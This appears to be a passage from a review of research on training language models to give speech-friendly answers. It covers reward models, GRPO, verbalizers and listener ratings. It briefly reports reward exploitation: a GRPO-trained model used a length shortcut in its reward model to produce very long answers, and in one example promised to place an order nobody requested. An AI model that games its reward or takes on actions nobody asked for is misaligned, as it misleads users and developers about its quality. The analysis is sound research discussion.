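The later comparisons had the same problem. When asked what the 0 said to the 8, the trained Falcon gave a generic greeting, while GPT-4 gave the joke's punchline, "Nice belt." A preference for GPT-4's answer here has nothing to do with its suitability for speech.

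Mixed labels are still reasonable if the aim is an assistant that people prefer overall, since an answer can be easy to listen to and still be useless, but they are a poor way to find out what listening changes. The study also has no model trained on the choices of people who read the same pairs, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from having labellers listen.

### A reward model that was right 99% of the time

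Thonet and colleagues gave the two answers in each pair similar content to separate style from usefulness. They made 262 pairs for the coffee shop and 300 for recipes, then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 10 or 100 of them. They repeated each experiment on five splits of the data.

Besides prompting and DPO, they compared four training methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) imitates the speech-friendly answers.
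- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model write ten answers, scores them with a reward model and makes the better ones more likely.
- *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* also has the model write ten answers, but then trains it to imitate the highest-scoring ones.
- FaST does the same with the 40-feature reward described earlier in place of a conventional reward model.

With 100 training pairs, the conventional reward model picked the speech-friendly answer more often than FaST's did, slightly in the coffee shop and clearly on recipes (99.8% against 91.4%). But FaST produced more speech-friendly answers than either method that used the conventional reward, and its answers were at least as helpful.

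Thonet and colleagues suggest that the conventional reward model learned properties that identify the right answer in a pair but don't fully match what makes text suitable for speech. A simplified reward shows how this can happen:

$$r(y)=a\,s(y)+b\,\ell(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is 1 if the answer writes its numbers as words and 0 otherwise, $\ell(y)$ is its length, and $a$ and $b$ are learned weights. The speech-friendly answers in the training data tend to be longer and to contain no digits. When the speech-friendly answer in a pair differs from the other in both ways, a reward based only on spelled-out numbers ($b=0$) and one based only on length ($a=0$) both pick it, so accuracy on such pairs can't distinguish the two rewards.

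The difference appears when the model writes its own candidates. If all ten contain "$3.45", $s$ is zero for each, so only length can distinguish them. Training then rewards the longest candidate, and the model keeps writing the price in digits.

Thonet and colleagues didn't test which shortcut their reward model had learned, but the lengths of the answers are suggestive:

| Version, with 100 training pairs | Coffee shop: characters | Recipes: characters |
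|---|---|---|
| Original model, no speech rules | 186 | 481 |
| Prompt with 25 rules (no training) | 179 | 548 |
| SFT | 221 | 682 |
| DPO | 292 | 733 |
| GRPO, conventional reward | 1,339 | 1,028 |
| Rejection sampling, conventional reward | 206 | 694 |
| FaST | 435 | 902 |
| Speech-friendly reference answers | 231 | 813 |

GRPO lengthened the average coffee-shop answer from about 13 seconds of speech to a minute and a half. When asked the price of banana bread, the GRPO-trained model gave it as "$3.45" and then promised to place an order that nobody had requested. Rejection sampling with the same reward model barely changed the length, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the growth. GRPO may have exploited the reward model's weaknesses more.

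FaST also learned to favour long answers, but this bias is visible in its weights. In the coffee-shop reward, compact number formats have a weight of −0.50, a conversational tone has +0.33 and conciseness has −0.12. Setting the conciseness weight to zero shortened the answers from 435 characters to 336 and barely changed their pattern score (from 4.73 to 4.74). A conventional reward model has no single weight that a developer could change in this way.

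Other learned weights may need the same treatment. The coffee-shop reward slightly penalises exact times (−0.10) and exact prices (−0.05), even though a customer who asks when the shop closes needs an exact time. The penalties probably arose because the unfriendly answers wrote times and prices in digits.

A developer who can write a hundred good spoken answers may not need a reward. Thonet and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning was highly competitive when given 100 examples, and that FaST's advantage was clearest with ten.

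### Rewriting symbols after the fact

Developers can also leave the model alone and rewrite its output. The simplest version is *text normalization*, which turns figures, symbols and abbreviations into words but keeps the content. Thonet and colleagues tested PolyNorm, a method that prompts a language model with worked examples of such conversions:

| Method | Coffee shop: pattern score | Coffee shop: helpfulness | Coffee shop: seconds per answer | Recipes: pattern score | Recipes: seconds per answer |
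|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.84 | 4.72 | 1.6 | 3.86 | 4.4 |
| Original model, then PolyNorm | 4.92 | 4.72 | 3.4 | 4.88 | 8.5 |
| FaST | 4.73 | 4.86 | 1.6 | 4.56 | 4.4 |

PolyNorm had the best pattern scores and needed no preference training, but it roughly doubled the time per answer. Thonet and colleagues cite this delay as a reason to train the original model. But in their figures, FaST takes exactly as long as the original model, which is surprising because FaST's answers were about twice as long.

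Normalization fixes pronunciation and little else, so the written-style kettle answer would still be 105 words long.

### When the answer is also the working

Shortening an answer is riskier when the model works through the problem in the answer itself. Writing out intermediate steps, known as *chain-of-thought reasoning*, helps a language model with problems it can't solve in one step. A model told to speak briefly may write fewer of the steps it needs.

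In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step, prompted it to give speech-friendly answers, or fine-tuned it on short spoken-style solutions. In the fourth approach, they left the model's reasoning unchanged and had a smaller model, the *verbalizer*, turn it into spoken text.

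| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K correct | SciBench correct | Words per GSM8K answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, read aloud | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 |
| Speech-friendly prompt | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 |
| Speech-friendly fine-tuning | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 |
| Verbalizer, after the reasoning | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 |
| Verbalizer, during the reasoning | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 |

One problem describes three classes of 20 pupils, with equal numbers of boys and girls overall. The first class has 15 girls and the second has 12, and the question is how many boys are in the third. The step-by-step version calculated that there are 30 girls in total, so the third class has three girls and 17 boys. The fine-tuned model's answer was short and easy to follow, but it skipped the total number of girls, wrongly treated all 60 pupils as boys and put 37 of them in a class of 20.

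How much a prompt lowered scores varied widely between models. On SciBench, the speech-friendly prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 28.3% to 22.8% and GPT-4o mini's from 55.6% to 34.5%. It also didn't keep the science answers short. GPT-4o mini still averaged 214 words, about 85 seconds of speech, because models tended to return to written reasoning when a problem was hard.

The fine-tuning result may overstate how much speaking briefly hurts performance. The researchers trained the model on summaries written by another model, and the training itself could have caused some of the decline. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fine-tuned Qwen improved from 30.0% to 32.7%. Woo and colleagues attribute this to facts it learned from the training data.

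The trade-off is also avoidable. A model that reasons in hidden text before it answers can do all the working it needs and still give a short reply. The three models in these tests were ordinary chat models from 2024, which did their working in the visible answer. For a newer reasoning model, the trade-off depends on whether the training or prompt that shortens the reply also changes the hidden reasoning.

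### A second model to do the talking

The verbalizer separates the two jobs. Woo and colleagues' faster version, called ReVerT, works while the reasoning is still in progress:

1. The reasoning model receives the question and starts to write its working.
2. The verbalizer reads that working in segments, divided at places such as line breaks.
3. After each segment, it produces a single marker that means either "keep reading" or "start speaking".
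4. If it starts speaking, it writes a short spoken-style summary of what it has read since the last one and sends it to the synthesiser.
5. It then returns to reading. After the last segment, the program makes it speak.

Suitable training data didn't exist, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini produce it from 7,473 arithmetic problems and 4,000 factual questions. The model answered each one step by step, summarised the solution for a listener, then placed each part of the summary directly after the reasoning it covered. The summaries had to keep all essential information, follow the order of the reasoning and avoid repeating the question.

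The training objective teaches the verbalizer both what to say and when to stay silent:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i\in V}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid Q,x_{<i})-\sum_{i\in T}\log p_\theta(c\mid Q,x_{<i})$$

- $Q$ is the question, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the combined reasoning and summaries, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it.
- $V$ contains the positions inside the spoken summaries, including the markers that open and close them.
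- $T$ contains the positions in the reasoning.
- $c$ is the "keep reading" marker.

The first sum is ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries. The second trains the verbalizer to predict "keep reading" throughout the reasoning, so it never learns to solve the problem itself and can therefore be small. The main version had three billion parameters. A version with half a billion reached 91.4% on GSM8K, but only 42.1% on SciBench.

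Woo and colleagues' results suggest that the verbalizer can add errors, although they argue that it adds no new risk because it only rephrases. Accuracy on SciBench fell by 3.5 points with ReVerT, so the verbalizer seems to have lost or garbled some correct answers. With Llama on the factual questions, the version that verbalized after the reasoning was right more often than the reasoning itself (22.3% against 18.0%). The researchers attribute this to facts the verbalizer had learned in training, which means that it sometimes changed the content.

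### A few seconds of silence

The median delay before writing began was 8.1 seconds when the verbalizer waited for the complete reasoning, and 2.7 seconds with ReVerT. Both setups then took almost half a second to produce the first piece of spoken text. The synthesiser therefore received text after about 3.2 seconds with ReVerT, compared with 0.6 seconds with the unmodified model.

A three-second pause is noticeable in conversation, and it cancels out the time that streaming saves in a well-designed cascade. Woo and colleagues suggest covering it with a phrase such as "Let me think". But the user probably cares more about when the solution arrives. At 150 words a minute, and ignoring the synthesiser's own delay, speaking the full reasoning takes about 62 seconds from question to finish. ReVerT takes about 21 seconds, and the slower verbalizer takes 25.

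Because ReVerT speaks early, it could tell the user about an approach it later abandons, a drawback that these timings don't measure. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A listener can't ignore a retraction as easily as a reader can skip crossed-out text. The training examples used straightforward step-by-step solutions, so this problem would rarely have come up.

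ReVerT also has to put the result near the end because it speaks in the order of the reasoning. A verbalizer that waits for the reasoning to finish could start with the result, as OpenAI advises after a lookup, then explain it if the user wants. Woo and colleagues didn't test this possible advantage because they trained their slower version to follow the same order.

### What listeners noticed

Woo and colleagues asked people to listen to answers to 20 questions from each dataset, with three ratings per answer. All the answers used Qwen2.5-7B, and the same speech system read them aloud. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

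| Version | Arithmetic: concise | Arithmetic: overall | Facts: concise | Facts: overall | Science: concise | Science: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning read aloud | 3.72 | 4.28 | 2.92 | 3.53 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Speech-friendly prompt | 3.67 | 4.17 | 4.23 | 4.35 | 3.02 | 4.03 |
| Speech-friendly fine-tuning | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Verbalizer, after the reasoning | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.10 | 4.33 | 4.02 | 4.28 |
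| Verbalizer, during the reasoning | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.07 | 4.28 |

Most of the averages have a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences mean little. For arithmetic, listeners liked the full reasoning about as much overall as the verbalized answers. They rated it clearly less concise, but gave it 4.55 for naturalness and 4.48 for ease of understanding, compared with a slightly lower 4.23 for ReVerT on understanding.

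These ratings are surprisingly high for answers that averaged 67 non-vocalizable characters. The speech system, GPT-4o mini TTS, may have handled the notation well, or people who have just read an arithmetic problem may not mind hearing it worked through.

On factual questions, however, the simple prompt had the highest overall score. The verbalizers also did much better than the full reasoning, which scored only 3.53 overall. Someone who asks which country a king's mother came from just wants the name of a country. On science questions, the verbalizers' lead in overall quality was too small to rule out chance.

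The ratings also barely reflected accuracy. On arithmetic, the fine-tuned model scored 4.33 overall and the verbalizer that waited scored 4.37, though the fine-tuned model got almost a third of the full test set wrong and the verbalizer only 7%. The criteria didn't include correctness, and people have little chance to check a calculation while listening. Developers who train on listeners' choices therefore need a separate check on accuracy, or they may reward wrong answers for being short and pleasant to hear.

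### When a long answer is right

Some requests need an answer longer than 44 words. A pupil who asks for help with the three classes wants to hear the steps, while a teacher checking the answer may want only "seventeen". Woo and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer offers no control over the level of detail.

They suggest that making an answer easier to understand may take extra detail and repetition, which would make it less concise. Their evidence for this is weak. Understanding correlated less with the other ratings than those ratings did with one another, but it still correlated positively with conciseness (0.59). Concise answers therefore tended to be easier to understand, at least among the ones they tested.

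Recipes are a clearer case. Thonet and colleagues' speech-friendly recipes average 813 characters, or about 55 seconds of speech, and much of that is quantities. FaST's recipe for pork chops leaves out most quantities. For example, it calls for pepper, oregano and garlic powder without giving amounts. The request had already listed the amounts, so the omission isn't exactly an error, but a cook with messy hands may want to hear them again. The pattern score can't detect the omission because it penalises badly written quantities but not missing ones.

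In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, when listeners preferred the untrained Falcon to the trained one, greater completeness was a reason 19% of the time. A fixed length penalty would count against those answers. Listener labels can avoid this because the labeller hears the request and can judge whether it needs a long reply.

A verbalizer makes it easier to give a short spoken answer first, because the full written answer still exists. If the user asks for more, the system could verbalize another part of the written answer without solving the problem again. Woo and colleagues' system handles only single exchanges, so nobody has yet tested whether it could do this smoothly.

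### Which text should the label train?

A system with a verbalizer produces a written answer and a spoken one, so developers must decide which of them a label applies to. A sensible division would be:

| Question for the judge | Suitable judge | Part to train |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning correct and complete? | A text judge that reads the written answer | Reasoning model |
| Does the spoken text keep the result and any essential warnings? | A text judge that reads both texts | Verbalizer |
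| Is the spoken text too long or dense? | People who listen, or a text judge with a rubric checked against them | Verbalizer |
| Does the voice sound natural and pronounce words correctly? | People who listen, or an audio judge | Synthesiser |

Training the reasoning model on brevity labels would risk the kind of loss that fine-tuning caused on GSM8K. A text judge's preference for headings and detail does less harm when it affects only the written answer, because the verbalizer removes the headings and much of the detail. But a wordier reasoning model still takes longer to finish and gives the verbalizer more to compress.

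Woo and colleagues kept the reasoning model fixed and trained the verbalizer on example summaries, without preference labels, so they didn't test this arrangement. *WavAlign* gives some indirect support for matching each label to one part of a system. Its reward model scores the audio of the reply, but the resulting preference updates change only the text tokens, which determine the wording. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples keeps the speech tokens stable. The researchers chose this design because automatic judges agreed with people more closely about meaning than about sound, and because a single score spread over many speech tokens gave a noisy training signal.

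The division would also help with the objection to SpeechPref. Developers could have the verbalizer produce two spoken versions of one written answer and ask listeners which they prefer. Both versions would draw on the same knowledge and reasoning, so the choice would mostly reflect how much each version included and how it was expressed. Before training on the pair, developers could use a text judge to check that neither version left out anything essential.
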